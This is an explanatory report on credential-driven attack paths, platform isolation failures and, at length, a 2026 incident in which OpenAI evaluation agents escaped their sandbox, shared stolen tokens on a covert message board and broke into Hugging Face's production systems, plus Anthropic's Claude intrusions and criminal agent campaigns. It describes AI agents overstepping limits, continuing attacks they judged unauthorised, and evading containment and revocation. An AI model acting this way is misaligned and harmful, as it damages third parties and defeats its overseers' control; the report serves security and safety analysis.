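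One account can lead to another even when no one has made an obvious mistake. *Experimenting Quantitative Evaluation Tools for Monitoring Operational Security* (Ortalo, Deswarte and Kaâniche) gives the example of a user who lets a trusted colleague act on their behalf. If the colleague then lets a third person act on the colleague's behalf, that person can also act for the first user, who never agreed to it.

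Ortalo and colleagues also gave each arrow a success rate, λ, so that the average effort for one step is 1/λ. The average effort for a single path is the sum of these values. If every step in the six-account example takes a day on average, a thief with only one route from A to D needs two days. With both routes open, a thief who pursues every available lead needs 1.25 days:

- It takes half a day on average to get into either B or C, because two attempts are running at once.
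- It takes another half day for the next success, which is equally likely to be D or the other of the two accounts.
- If it is the other account, the thief has two ways into D and needs half a day more. This happens half the time, so it adds a quarter of a day to the average.

Removing only B's credential for D therefore has some value, because it raises the average time to get to D from 1.25 days to two, even though A's reach stays at five.

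Ortalo and colleagues used their measures to monitor a large computer system for more than a year. Real attacks were too rare to test whether the measures predicted them, so the researchers could only check whether each large change in a measure had a sensible cause.

*Heat-ray* (Dunagan, Zheng and Simon, 2009), from Microsoft's research laboratory, provides the best measurement of how access spreads in a real organisation. It introduced the term "identity snowball attack" for an intrusion that starts on one machine, uses the identities of the people logged in there to take over other machines, and repeats the process on each new one. A second login factor doesn't prevent this, just as it doesn't prevent the use of a stolen access token.

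The researchers built a graph of 197,631 machines, 91,563 accounts and 62,725 security groups in a single unnamed organisation, using data from eight and a half days in March 2007. They then picked 1,000 machines at random from those that someone had logged in to. An intruder starting from any one of 981 of these machines could have reached more than 1,000 others. The researchers calculated this from logins and permissions, and nobody attempted the attack.

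Heat-ray searched for the changes that would most break up the graph as a whole, and learned from an administrator's decisions which changes were practical. The first round produced only 78 approved changes, but they cut the number of dangerous starting machines from 981 to 453. After ten rounds, the number was 41. Some of the first-round changes removed administrator rights from groups with thousands of members. Most concerned automated scripts that logged in to many machines with one powerful account, much as a machine-learning team might copy one broad token into every training job.

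Simpler rules did much worse. Taking administrator rights away from the groups with the most members and machines left 503 dangerous starting points, and limiting powerful accounts to one machine each left 776. Applying both rules left more than 240. Like the example with D, these results support choosing which credentials to remove based on their effect on the whole graph, although the evidence comes from one organisation almost twenty years ago.

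Dunagan and colleagues knew of no such attack inside a large company at the time. In a recent one, according to SpecterOps (2025), the ransomware group Storm-0501 repeatedly stole credentials and moved between machines until it controlled the victim's internal network, then crossed into the victim's cloud accounts. SpecterOps argues that products for managing permissions and privileged logins could not have prevented this. The company sells software that maps attack paths, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

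No one seems to have made a similar measurement for machine-learning teams. It would be difficult because Heat-ray needed all the logins and permissions in one database, and a machine-learning project's credentials are spread across several companies.

### Why hubs and compute platforms sit at junctions

Many laptops, notebooks and automated jobs hold keys to model hubs and compute platforms. These platforms often store their customers' keys to cloud storage, model providers and code hosts.

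A customer's account on such a platform should give access only to that customer's keys. The platform's internal systems have to handle every customer's keys, so a credential for those systems can give access to far more than any customer's token can.

GitGuardian's *Breaking MCP Server Hosting* describes a flaw that its researchers found in June 2025 in Smithery, a company that hosts MCP servers for AI agents. The flaw exposed an internal key that Smithery needed for storing container images. The key also allowed anyone who had it to run code on more than 3,000 hosted applications, most of them customers' servers. On one server, the researchers showed they could read an API key that a user's software had sent with a request. The same method would have worked on the other servers, potentially exposing the keys of thousands of customers.

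Smithery's supplier used the same type of credential for storing images and controlling machines, which made it easy to give the key too much access. Smithery replaced the key the day after GitGuardian reported the problem and completed its fix a day later. GitGuardian found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

An attacker used a similar route to break into Vercel, a company that hosts websites and serverless applications. Trend Micro traces the attack to malicious software that infected Context.ai, the maker of an AI tool that a Vercel employee used, in about February 2026. Vercel (2026) says that the attacker used access to Context.ai to take over the employee's work Google account, and then the employee's Vercel account. From there the attacker got into Vercel's internal systems and decrypted environment variables that customers had stored without marking them "sensitive".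 These could include API keys and database passwords, each of which might give access to another company's systems.

A customer who was careful with every laptop and notebook could still have had a key exposed because someone at Vercel had connected an AI tool to a work account, and the customer had no way to see that connection. Vercel warned that deleting a project or even a whole account would not remove the risk, and told customers to replace the keys first. It found a few more compromised accounts when it widened its investigation, and closed the incident in October 2026.

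### The 2024 access to Spaces secrets

Hugging Face had a similar incident two years earlier. On May 31, 2024, according to BTW Media, the company disclosed unauthorised access to Spaces, its service for hosted applications. It had detected the access earlier that week and suspected that the intruder had read some of the secrets developers had stored in their applications' settings. Developers who followed the official advice on where to store keys were therefore still at risk. The company did not confirm how many users or applications were affected, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face issues warning after detecting 'unauthorized access' to its Spaces platform*.

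Hugging Face revoked the hub tokens it found among the exposed secrets. It emailed their owners before the public announcement, according to SC Media's *AI firm Hugging Face discloses leak of secrets on its Spaces platform*. It could not revoke keys issued by other companies, so it recommended that users replace "any key or token". TechTarget's *Hugging Face tokens exposed, attack scope unknown* reports that the company also hired forensic specialists and informed the police and data protection authorities.

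The company then changed how it stored and issued credentials. It removed organisation tokens, which made it easier to trace who had done what. It also improved how it found and cancelled leaked tokens, and encouraged users to switch to fine-grained tokens, which had become the default. A stolen fine-grained token can give an attacker access to far less than a classic one.

TechRadar's *Hugging Face reveals "unauthorized access" to AI model hosting platform* quotes the company as saying it had introduced a key management service for Spaces secrets. Such a service keeps encryption keys separate from the data and controls which systems may use them, so someone who copies only the stored secrets can't read them. But a running application needs its secrets in readable form, so an intruder who takes over the application, or another system with permission to decrypt them, can still read them. At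 Vercel, the attacker was able to decrypt customers' values after getting into the internal systems.

### Isolation between customers of shared platforms

AI platforms commonly run many customers' programs on the same group of machines, and rely on isolation to stop one customer's program from reaching another's data. Isolation matters more on these platforms than on an ordinary website because they exist to run customers' code. A training job is a program, and some older model formats can also contain code. An attacker can therefore sign up as a customer and run code inside the platform from the start.

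In research published in April 2024, Wiz tested whether access to one Hugging Face account could lead to others by uploading a model that contained its own code. The researchers got out of the area reserved for their model and found secrets that let them move further through the system, where they could have reached other customers' private models. Applications running on Spaces were well isolated, but the system that built them was not, and from there the researchers could read and overwrite other customers' container images in a shared store.

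Wiz recommended preventing customers' programs from taking on the identity of the machine they run on, and requiring a login even for internal image stores. Hugging Face said that it had resolved all the issues, more strictly separated the areas where models run, and begun continuously monitoring its cloud settings. It uses Wiz's products for that monitoring, so the two companies also have a commercial relationship. Hugging Face kept accepting the older model format, with scans and warnings, because many people still used it.

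Wiz had similar results with AI Core, a service from the business software company SAP that lets customers train and run models. Wiz's *SAPwned* reports that the researchers started with an ordinary customer's permissions and gained administrator access to the machines that ran the service. They could then read the keys that the platform held for their own accounts at AWS, an SAP database service and Docker Hub. They could have read other customers' keys in the same way.

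Several of SAP's internal systems accepted requests from anyone on the internal network without requiring a credential. Rotating keys would not have blocked this access, because it didn't depend on a stored key. SAP fixed the first flaw and replaced the relevant secrets within about three weeks, but Wiz's researchers found a way around the fix. SAP completed the fixes in May 2024, nearly four months after the first report. Wiz says no customer data was compromised.

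SAP's AI service was the third in which Wiz found weak isolation, after Hugging Face and Replicate, according to SC Media's *SAP AI Core flaws show risks of training AI in shared environments*. The problem has therefore occurred at both young AI companies and an established software firm. Three cases can't establish how common it is, because Wiz chose which services to examine and published its successes.

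Tarre (2026) reports in *Dify flaws expose cross-tenant AI data, Zafran says* that the security company Zafran found four flaws in Dify, a platform for building AI applications. Three could expose one customer's data to another on Dify's cloud service. One allowed previews of files that other customers had uploaded, which could contain credentials. According to SecurityWeek, Dify fixed the flaws in version 1.14.2, but organisations that run their own copy have to install the update themselves.

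In all these isolation studies, researchers got through the barriers and reported what they found. In July 2026, however, an AI agent system broke into Hugging Face's production infrastructure and gained access to several credentials used by the company's services, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

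## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

The agents belonged to OpenAI, though neither company knew this when Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI confirmed its involvement five days later. In August, it published a technical report that lists the credentials its agents used, often with times to the minute. Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also investigated how the agents behaved. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged information on a shared message board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

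OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can exploit software weaknesses. It had switched off some safeguards on its public models to measure their full ability. The agents worked in isolated environments that were supposed to have no internet access. A few used GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, and most used an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. Agents got out of isolation and looked online for material about their test, some of which they expected to find on Hugging Face. They exploited previously unknown software flaws at both companies and used credentials at almost every stage.

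### The credential OpenAI gave its agents

OpenAI deliberately gave agents the first credential in the case. Agents often need to install software, so the credential let them log in to an internal package registry, a server that keeps copies of software packages from the internet. Many separate jobs shared it. The credential was meant for reading packages, but in May agents found that they could also use it to leave files for one another, and they began exchanging messages through the registry. They didn't need a software flaw to do this, so the credential allowed more than OpenAI had intended.

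On June 26, agents exploited a flaw to gain administrator access with the shared credential. A monitoring alert the next day led OpenAI's staff to the evaluation, but the on-call team advised that it could continue. The agents' traffic brought the registry down on July 4. OpenAI took it offline the next day, revoked the agents' credentials, removed the shared credential from new jobs and brought a rebuilt registry online on July 6. The rebuild erased the old messages.

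OpenAI resumed the evaluations on July 7. The first agents in the data that Wijk and colleagues studied started at about 21:00 UTC that day, and OpenAI records that agents were back on the internet at 00:06. By the following afternoon they had a new message board in a part of the registry that required no login, so they no longer needed the credential OpenAI had revoked.

The message board made every credential found afterward more dangerous, because an agent that found one could post it for hundreds of others, including agents that started days later and had never seen where it leaked. One GPT-5.6 Sol agent, for example, took a Hugging Face production credential from the board and used it to read ten protected rows of a dataset.

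### Seven Hugging Face tokens in May

Agents had used other people's Hugging Face tokens two months before the intrusion. On May 13, an agent in a training run needed a protein database file that was missing from its task. It had some internet access through a controlled web cache, and it guessed that the file might have come from Hugging Face. It searched the site using one user's token, which was already public. OpenAI doesn't say where the token leaked.

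On May 26, agents in another research job found six more public tokens and used them to write to Hugging Face. They created a private dataset repository, then published a small Space that relayed web requests to other sites. The Space was online 45 minutes after their first recorded write, and five minutes later an agent sent a Google search through it. By 21:08 UTC the agents had set up a second relay from another user's account. They also asked for access to two restricted benchmark datasets.

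A write token for a model hub can therefore give its holder a little computing power and an internet connection, as well as access to the owner's files. The only sign to the owner may be an unfamiliar application in the account. The relay was probably useful because OpenAI's web cache restricted which sites agents could visit.

OpenAI has no evidence that the May 26 activity was connected to the July intrusion. It doesn't say when any of the seven tokens stopped working or whether anyone revoked them at the time. One of its internal teams noticed an agent using the message board and getting forbidden internet access in late May, but this did not lead to a wider response.

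In September, Reuters reported that agents had hijacked Hugging Face user accounts and probed the site for weaknesses as early as May. CNA's *Exclusive-OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026) attributes this to researchers who reviewed the activity. *AI Agents Infiltrated Hugging Face Months Before Hack* (Cross, 2026) reports that the independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller found two compromised accounts and signs that agents had mapped parts of the platform's network. OpenAI reviewed the findings and privately notified Hugging Face. Neither OpenAI nor the researchers found direct evidence linking this activity to the July intrusion.

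Cross also writes that the agents were "already inside Hugging Face's systems" on May 13, which goes further than these findings. Using a customer's account and sending odd files to a server is different from controlling the company's own machines, and agents are not known to have done that until July 11.

### Four accounts on four other services

In an update on July 28, OpenAI (2026) said that agents had used public credentials to get into four accounts on four services besides Hugging Face during the intrusion, and into a few more during other evaluations. The agents used one of the four accounts to relay traffic and prepare attacks, and another to store data. They only read from the other two, and did not use them to get further into Hugging Face. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI agent did more than hack Hugging Face* (2026) describes all four as compromised, which is accurate but doesn't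 show how little two of them contributed.

The data storage account appears to be at what OpenAI calls only "Organization 1", a company that hosts container images and similar files. At 18:14 UTC on July 9, agents found the account's credential in a public archive of Pastebin posts. They uploaded their first image 45 minutes later.

Until July 13, agents used this account to store replies from other services, more credentials, and files for attacks on Hugging Face and OpenAI's registry. OpenAI found no evidence that the agents affected the storage company's systems or data beyond this account. It is not clear when the credential stopped working. OpenAI identified the account during its investigation and began preserving and removing the public files in it around July 20, a week after the last use it reports.

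The relay was an application that a Modal customer had put on the public internet. It ran CyberGym, another test of hacking ability, and an agent looked there for answers from someone else's earlier test. The agent found nothing useful but exploited the application to run its own code, beginning at 08:30 UTC on July 9. By that evening, two agents had full control of the application's container.

The address that the agents attacked required no authentication. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's July statement that agents used exposed credentials to get into all four accounts. One possible explanation is that an agent had also posted an API key for the application on the message board. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) likewise says the application had a weak API key. The key may have worked for some requests and been unnecessary for others.

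The agents used the container to send requests to other services with stolen credentials, pass traffic through temporary connections and publish results where other agents could read them. They also used it as the starting point for much of their work inside Hugging Face. All this ran on the customer's account, but the customer might have seen nothing wrong in Modal's login records, since nobody had logged in.

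Modal said that its "platform and isolation were not compromised in any way". OpenAI's report supports this. It describes agents controlling one customer's container and using its internet connection, without reaching other customers or Modal's own systems. The isolation that failed in Wiz's tests of Hugging Face and SAP therefore held at Modal. But isolation only protects a platform's other customers, and doesn't stop a compromised container from sending requests to the rest of the internet. The agents used the container until July 13, when Hugging Face contacted Modal to have them locked out.

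### Fourteen write tokens in a public dataset

On the morning of July 9, an agent found a Hugging Face dataset that looked useful but was open only to users its owner had approved. It asked on the message board whether anyone had Hugging Face credentials. At 09:41 UTC on July 10, another agent found 14 working user tokens in a public Hugging Face dataset. It confirmed that they gave write access and posted them to the board. In its reasoning, it called this a "MAJOR BREAKTHROUGH" and wrote, "We now have existing HF accounts".

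Wijk and colleagues put the number at two. They had not seen OpenAI's report when they wrote theirs, and they relied on AI agents to search a very large set of transcripts, so they may have missed some. OpenAI gives its figure in its report and in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary it published the same day. The agent referred to "multiple accounts", which fits either number. The difference hardly affects the outcome, because one working write token was enough for the next step.

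According to the summary, the agent "reconstructed" the tokens, so they may not have been in their usual form. That could explain why automatic scanning had missed them. If so, the agent recognised credentials that a fixed search pattern would overlook. But the tokens may also have remained valid because Hugging Face's automatic revocation covers only Enterprise organisations.

The tokens let agents act as existing users to create repositories, upload datasets and ask other users for access to restricted data. Some agents recognised that they had no right to do this. One wrote that the agents were "attacking third-party HF using leaked token", called this arguably unauthorised, and continued. Others refused to take part.

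No one has published when each of the 14 tokens stopped working. Hugging Face said it revoked the affected credentials and tokens, and the agents still running on July 13 noticed that their Hugging Face keys no longer worked. One wrote on the board that a token was now invalid, so that others wouldn't waste time on it.

### Production credentials from July 11 to 13

Hugging Face's servers automatically process the datasets that users upload. Early on July 11, the agent that had found the 14 tokens uploaded a dataset that made one of these servers return internal information, including credentials for the production systems that run Hugging Face's public service. Twenty-six minutes later, the credentials were on the message board. Agents could then use Hugging Face's own credentials as well as its users'.

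Agents began running commands on the servers at 16:07 UTC that day, and eventually ran commands on 41 of them. They found many more credentials there, including some in the stores where Hugging Face's programs look up their keys. The table lists the main credentials from OpenAI's timeline.

| When (UTC) | Credential | What agents did with it |
|---|---|---|
| July 11, 05:04 | Hub and cloud credentials from a processing server | Posted them to the board, where other agents used them to read private data |
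| July 11, 19:32 | Private key for code repositories, and a token for the company's login system | Marked them for later use |
| July 11, 20:18 | Key for the company's VPN, a private network for staff and internal systems | Connected the container on Modal to the network the next day |
| July 11, 21:06 | User token for the company's messaging platform | Confirmed that it worked |
| July 11, around midnight | Secret for the tool that manages access to clusters | Listed about 54 clusters |
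| July 12, 09:50 | A storage token that agents made with stolen signing material | Downloaded a 731 MB private file from a user's account |
| July 12, 16:18 | Database credentials, a cloud account key and dozens of API keys for other companies' services | Collected them from servers in four cloud regions |

Hugging Face allowed access to its source code only from inside its private network, so a stolen code credential should have been useless elsewhere. But agents found both a code credential and the VPN key in the same set of systems. They used the key to connect the container on Modal to the network, then downloaded four private repositories through it.

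Agents made the storage token with signing material, the secret data a service uses to mark its tokens as genuine. Anyone with this material can produce new tokens, so revoking the known ones is not enough. The company also has to replace the signing material.

On July 13, agents used another stolen key to change a private source repository and start its automated build process. Someone closed the proposed change before it became part of any release. Hugging Face checked its published packages and container images, found them clean, and reported no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces. The agents' access might have let them affect Hugging Face's users, but there is no sign that they did.

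OpenAI's later list of stolen credentials is much longer than Hugging Face's first statement suggested. When Hugging Face wrote the statement, it was still assessing the damage and had already begun replacing secrets more widely as a precaution. This was the right decision, because a company that replaces only the keys it knows were stolen leaves the other stolen keys usable until it discovers their theft, perhaps a month later.

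Hugging Face ended the use of the production credentials by revoking and replacing them, rebuilding the compromised machines and locking the remaining agents out on July 13. By then, agents had also copied some of the credentials and private data to public datasets and to the outside storage account.

### Two credentials with very different reach

Hugging Face runs its services on clusters, which are groups of machines, called nodes, that are managed together. During the intrusion, agents tried two kinds of stolen cluster credential, and only one kind worked.

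A GPT-5.6 Sol agent took temporary credentials that identified their holder as one particular node. These credentials had almost no reach, in the sense used in the previous section. The agent could use them to read information about that node and the program it was running there. When it tried to list other parts of the cluster or read stored secrets, the cluster denied the requests.

The other credential was the secret for the access-management tool, which connects authorised people and programs to clusters. An agent using the unreleased model read this secret shortly before midnight on July 11. The agent used it to list about 54 clusters and obtain an administrator's view of one, without permission to change anything. Within hours, agents had also started their own programs in two connected clusters. OpenAI confirms access beyond listing for only a few of the 54 clusters.

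The credentials in the first result failed because of their narrow scope, not because they were temporary. They were still valid when the agent tried them, and the cluster accepted them as genuine. Their short lifetime would have helped only if the agent had waited until they expired, and agents in this intrusion usually tried a new credential within minutes or hours.

The narrow node credentials also protected less than they seem to, because the servers held other credentials too. The agent that read the access-management secret used a different token, taken from a compromised server. That token belonged to a program instead of the machine and had permission to read the secret. An intruder on a machine can use the broadest credential stored there, so limiting one credential achieves little if another can be used to reach the whole system.

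Removing that permission would have cut the most direct path from a dataset-processing server to the list of clusters. It might not have been enough, since agents were collecting many other keys at the same time. But Hugging Face could probably have removed the permission without disrupting anything, because a program that prepares datasets for display has no obvious reason to read the secret of a tool that connects to every cluster.

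### Would revoking the tokens have prevented the intrusion?

If Hugging Face had revoked the 14 exposed tokens before July 10, the agents would have lost the accounts through which they uploaded their first malicious dataset. OpenAI writes that an agent used the credentials to find and combine the flaws that let it run code on Hugging Face's servers. The same agent found the tokens and, 19 hours later, the first way to extract production credentials.

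The agents would also have had trouble replacing the tokens with accounts of their own. They tried to open accounts on July 10, after they had the tokens, and Hugging Face rejected some of them as bots because their requests came from an OpenAI server. Using an existing account avoids this check, just as using a stolen cloud key avoids an identity check. Wijk and colleagues don't say whether any agents succeeded in opening an account.

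Delay could have mattered more here than against a human intruder, who could have continued the next day. At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, many of the agents on the message board stopped at the same moment, including the ones coordinating the attack. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process ended them. Agents had first run commands on Hugging Face's servers a little over nine hours earlier. If a lack of tokens had delayed everything by ten hours, the coordinators would have stopped before any agent ran a command there.

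That calculation overstates the effect of revocation, because some of the work didn't require an account. Agents could have studied Hugging Face's public software and prepared their files while others looked for a way in. New agents also kept finding the message board after the coordinators had gone, and could have continued from the notes.

There are stronger reasons to doubt that revocation would have been enough. The agents needed only one account that could upload a dataset, and Hugging Face lets the public sign up. They already had a relay on Modal that could have hidden the origin of their requests. They could also have looked for other tokens. Agents had found seven in May, and Ayrey's count suggests that public datasets contained well over 200 working write tokens around the time of the intrusion, so revoking 14 of them would have left most still working.

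The tokens also didn't give access to Hugging Face's production systems by themselves. A write token is supposed to let its holder upload a dataset, and the uploads would have been harmless to the company's servers if they had been processed safely. Agents obtained every production credential in the table after exploiting flaws in that processing. Revoking the stolen tokens would have blocked this route only for their holders, while fixing the flaws would also have blocked it for anyone with a new account.

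OpenAI's registry offers a partial test of the question. In early July, OpenAI revoked the registry's shared credential and fixed the flaw that agents had used with it. Agents using the rebuilt registry found other flaws and a message board that needed no login, and they reached the internet within hours of the evaluations resuming. But they were already inside OpenAI's environment and had a server they could keep probing. Getting an account at a company that was rejecting them as bots might have taken longer.

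Revoking only the 14 tokens would probably have delayed the intrusion without preventing it. Revoking every exposed write token on the hub would have had a better chance of preventing it, particularly against agents with limited running time. It would also have protected the tokens' owners, whose accounts the agents used without permission. Hugging Face could have done this without predicting the attack, because it had issued the tokens and hosted the dataset that contained them.

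The agents could also have been stopped later. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI Hugging Face hack*, reports that researchers considered the attack noisy, old-fashioned and stoppable. They were judging how the agents behaved after they got in, when a quicker response or narrower production credentials could have limited what the agents took.

### Detection and the matching credentials

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with software that uses a language model to sort through security alerts and connect related ones. Agents were active on the servers for about two days before the company locked them out, and by then the attack had already lost most of its agents. July 11 and 12 were a weekend, and Hugging Face later changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a staff member within minutes "any day of the week", which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

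Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events and find out which credentials the intruder had touched. It first tried commercial models, but their providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, an open model. The analysis took hours instead of days, and running the model on its own machines kept the stolen credentials in the log from going to another company. On July 16, Hugging Face published its disclosure and advised all users to replace their access tokens as a precaution.

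OpenAI did not yet suspect its agents when it contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected its data. At 12:03 UTC on July 19, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual use of the package registry's cloud permissions, and staff traced the activity to ExploitGym.

That alert concerned a new break-in at OpenAI, which also began with a leftover credential. On July 13, agents had stolen the key that the registry used to sign administrator tokens. They left a copy in a part of the registry that anyone could read without logging in. On July 19, agents using a different unreleased model found the copy and used it to make themselves administrators. By 14:43 they had used other stolen credentials to read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud storage for keys, including credentials for the monitoring tool. OpenAI began stopping the evaluation at 17:37, more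 than five hours after the alert.

OpenAI's investigators identified the outside storage account from a file that agents had used in the attack on the registry, and preserved the account's contents. On July 20 they found Hugging Face credentials among the files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the intrusion into its systems. Willison calls this his favourite detail of the case, because OpenAI learned that it was responsible through a routine request to revoke keys.

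Besides the two matching credentials, Hugging Face's investigation had found the address of OpenAI's package registry and the same storage account, which made a coincidence very unlikely. The credentials alone could have been a coincidence, since the tokens were in a public dataset and two unrelated intruders might have found them. OpenAI told the public the next day. The companies could make the connection because Hugging Face had recorded which credentials it had replaced and OpenAI had saved the agents' files before removing them.

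## Other cases of AI agents using credentials they found

After OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic checked whether its own models had done anything similar. It found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems during tests, and all three involved credentials. Criminals have also directed agents to collect and use credentials on a much larger scale.

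### Anthropic's three incidents

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The company began the review on July 23, stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day, and had identified the three incidents by the next day. The incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six.

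In each run, Claude was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a machine in a made-up scenario and retrieve hidden information. The prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. But the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment. Unlike OpenAI's agents, Claude didn't have to break out of isolation. It got into the organisations' systems by basic means, such as weak passwords and endpoints that required no login.

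The most serious incident involved Claude Opus 4.7. The fictional company in its exercise had the same name as a real website. When Claude had trouble reaching the simulated target, it attacked the real company instead, in four runs. It extracted credentials for the company's applications and infrastructure, and got access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. In all four runs, Claude eventually recognised that the system was real and carried on. In two of them, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

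In the second incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious Python package on PyPI. The package was online for about an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it, and 15 real systems ran it. One was a security company's scanner, which routinely installs new packages to check them for malware. Claude obtained the company's credentials from the scanner and used them to get into more of the company's infrastructure. Claude hadn't known the company existed when it published the package.

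Mythos 5 had no PyPI account and worked hard to open one, and even tried to get money for a phone number. OpenAI's agents had not needed to open accounts at Hugging Face because they used leaked tokens for existing ones. Early in the run, Mythos 5 had reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year as 2026.

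In the third incident, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, using credentials from a publicly accessible debugging page and a common type of database flaw. It later noticed that the machine was in a cloud account unrelated to the exercise, concluded that the target was real, and stopped its attack without anyone telling it to.

The research model was the newest of the three. Anthropic says the pattern is consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but that it would need more tests to be confident. The models also saw different evidence, so the research model may have had an easier decision. It had found an unrelated cloud account, which is a fairly clear sign that something is wrong, whereas Opus 4.7 had found a company with the name it was looking for.

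Anthropic notified the three organisations on July 27. It reached two of them, and neither had noticed the intrusion. The earliest incidents dated from April, about three months before Anthropic found them.

### Criminals who direct agents

Before any of these tests, a criminal had used Claude Code to harvest credentials, break into networks and steal data for extortion, according to an August 2025 report from Anthropic. The operation may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers and emergency services.

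On November 28, 2025, an attacker found AWS credentials in publicly accessible storage and gained full administrator access to the account within eight minutes, according to TechNadu's *AI-Assisted Cloud Intrusion Compromises AWS Environment in 8 Minutes*. The attacker then moved through 19 identities (users and roles) in the account. Sysdig, the security company that investigated, found that the victim had probably created the user whose credentials were exposed to automate work with AI models. That user could read widely across the account but had only restricted permissions for the model service. Sysdig saw strong evidence that a language model had helped with the attack, though this is weaker than a record of an agent carrying it out.

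By autumn 2026, criminals no longer had to build such a system themselves because they could use ARTEX, an open-source tool in which AI agents test an organisation's security by trying to break in. Its developer released it in July and withdrew it on October 8 after reports of abuse, but others had already copied it. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), an alert from November 13, warns that some intrusions with the tool took less than three hours from choosing a target to gaining privileged access. Attackers took personal information on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. Another intrusion affected customers of ConnectWise's cloud backup service and made it possible to reach more than 2,250 other customer accounts.

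The FBI lists leaked credentials as one of many entry points, so exposed keys don't account for all of this damage. It also reports that agents tested what stolen cloud credentials permitted, and that some checks took less than a second. In another case, agents were able to forge an administrator's token because the victim had not rotated its authentication keys.

*Agentic Attacks* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) describes one ARTEX campaign in more detail. Wiz, where both work, linked a single operator, with varying confidence, to activity at more than a dozen organisations between late October and mid-November. In one successful intrusion, the agents used stolen credentials for a code host to read private repositories, then moved into the victim's cloud account and copied the secrets stored there. Meanwhile, they used a stolen token to collect other tokens from the same machine. One of those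 let them read another program's secrets, which led to control of the whole cluster. OpenAI's agents had benefited from a similarly broad token at Hugging Face.

Other reports give fewer details. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) describes a criminal who used a multi-agent system to steal thousands of third parties' credentials. TechRadar's *AntiFox AI agents hijacked by hackers* describes attackers who used AntiFox, another AI security tool, to search for credentials and get into AWS accounts.

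### Stolen keys that pay for the search

An AI gateway is a program that passes requests from a company's applications to several model providers. It holds the keys for those providers, so the applications don't need their own copies. Gateways attract attackers because they hold credentials, model access and cloud permissions in one place (SiliconANGLE, 2026). In the earlier example of six connected accounts, a gateway would be in D's position.

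Amazon learned that agents were hunting for these gateways from records the agents sent to its decoy servers. CJ Moses, the company's chief information security officer, described the finding in *Amazon Threat Intelligence observes threat actors running cybercrime campaigns with ARTEX AI agents* (2026). From October 3 to November 5, some of the decoys posed as services that run language models, and attackers' agents began using them as their own model. An agent has to send its model a record of its work so that the model can choose the next step. Amazon therefore received the agents' instructions, histories and logged findings.

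These records covered "hundreds of targets", according to Digital Matters' *AI Agents Are Hunting Exposed AI Gateways for API Keys* (2026). In one campaign, agents took model providers' keys from exposed gateways and other AI applications, tested them, and added the working ones to a shared pool. The campaign then used the pooled keys to pay for the models that searched for more keys.

People ran the campaign described in Baba Aissa (2026) to use expensive models at someone else's expense, though the headline, *Pirater pour survivre* ("hacking to survive"), suggests that the agents were trying to keep themselves alive. The case shows that stolen keys can pay for an agent's model calls in practice, which tests of self-replication in closed environments could not establish.

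The agents rated keys that had been public for more than 30 days as low-value, which is surprising because many leaked keys keep working for years. Perhaps the operators assumed that other thieves had already used up the credit on older keys. An old key could still be valuable to someone who wants the owner's data.

Amazon's evidence comes from decoys, not from a victim's investigation, and Application Security Standards' *AI Agents Target LiteLLM and Dify for API Keys* notes that details of the harm to victims are limited. The records are good evidence of what the operators were trying to do, but less reliable evidence of how much they gained, because they contain only the agents' own reports of success.

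### Attacks on AI developers and their tools

Thieves can also collect keys by breaking into the companies that store them for developers. In October 2026, Wiz linked nine disclosed incidents at AI developer platforms to attacks by agents, and McCarthy and Ramati counted another twenty related disclosures in about three weeks. Arghire (2026) reports in *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* that attackers had been stealing tokens for AI services and using AI tools to speed up their attacks. A breach at the coding tool OpenCode may have exposed the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keys of 1.4% of its users, according to *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (The Hacker News, 2026).

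Malicious packages reach developers directly. In the largest campaign of the first half of 2026, a group called TeamPCP used them to steal developers' credentials. Wiz's *Cloud Threat Highlights* says the campaign moved through hundreds of organisations. One victim was GitHub, where the attackers compromised an employee's credentials through a malicious code editor extension and got into internal repositories.

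The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) describes how attackers used a leaked master key for the gateway program LiteLLM, which nobody had revoked, to steal GitHub tokens and then to publish a malicious package that stole more credentials. That October, attackers also put a credential stealer into a release of LiteLLM itself, according to The Hacker News' *LiteLLM Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Delivering Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (2026).

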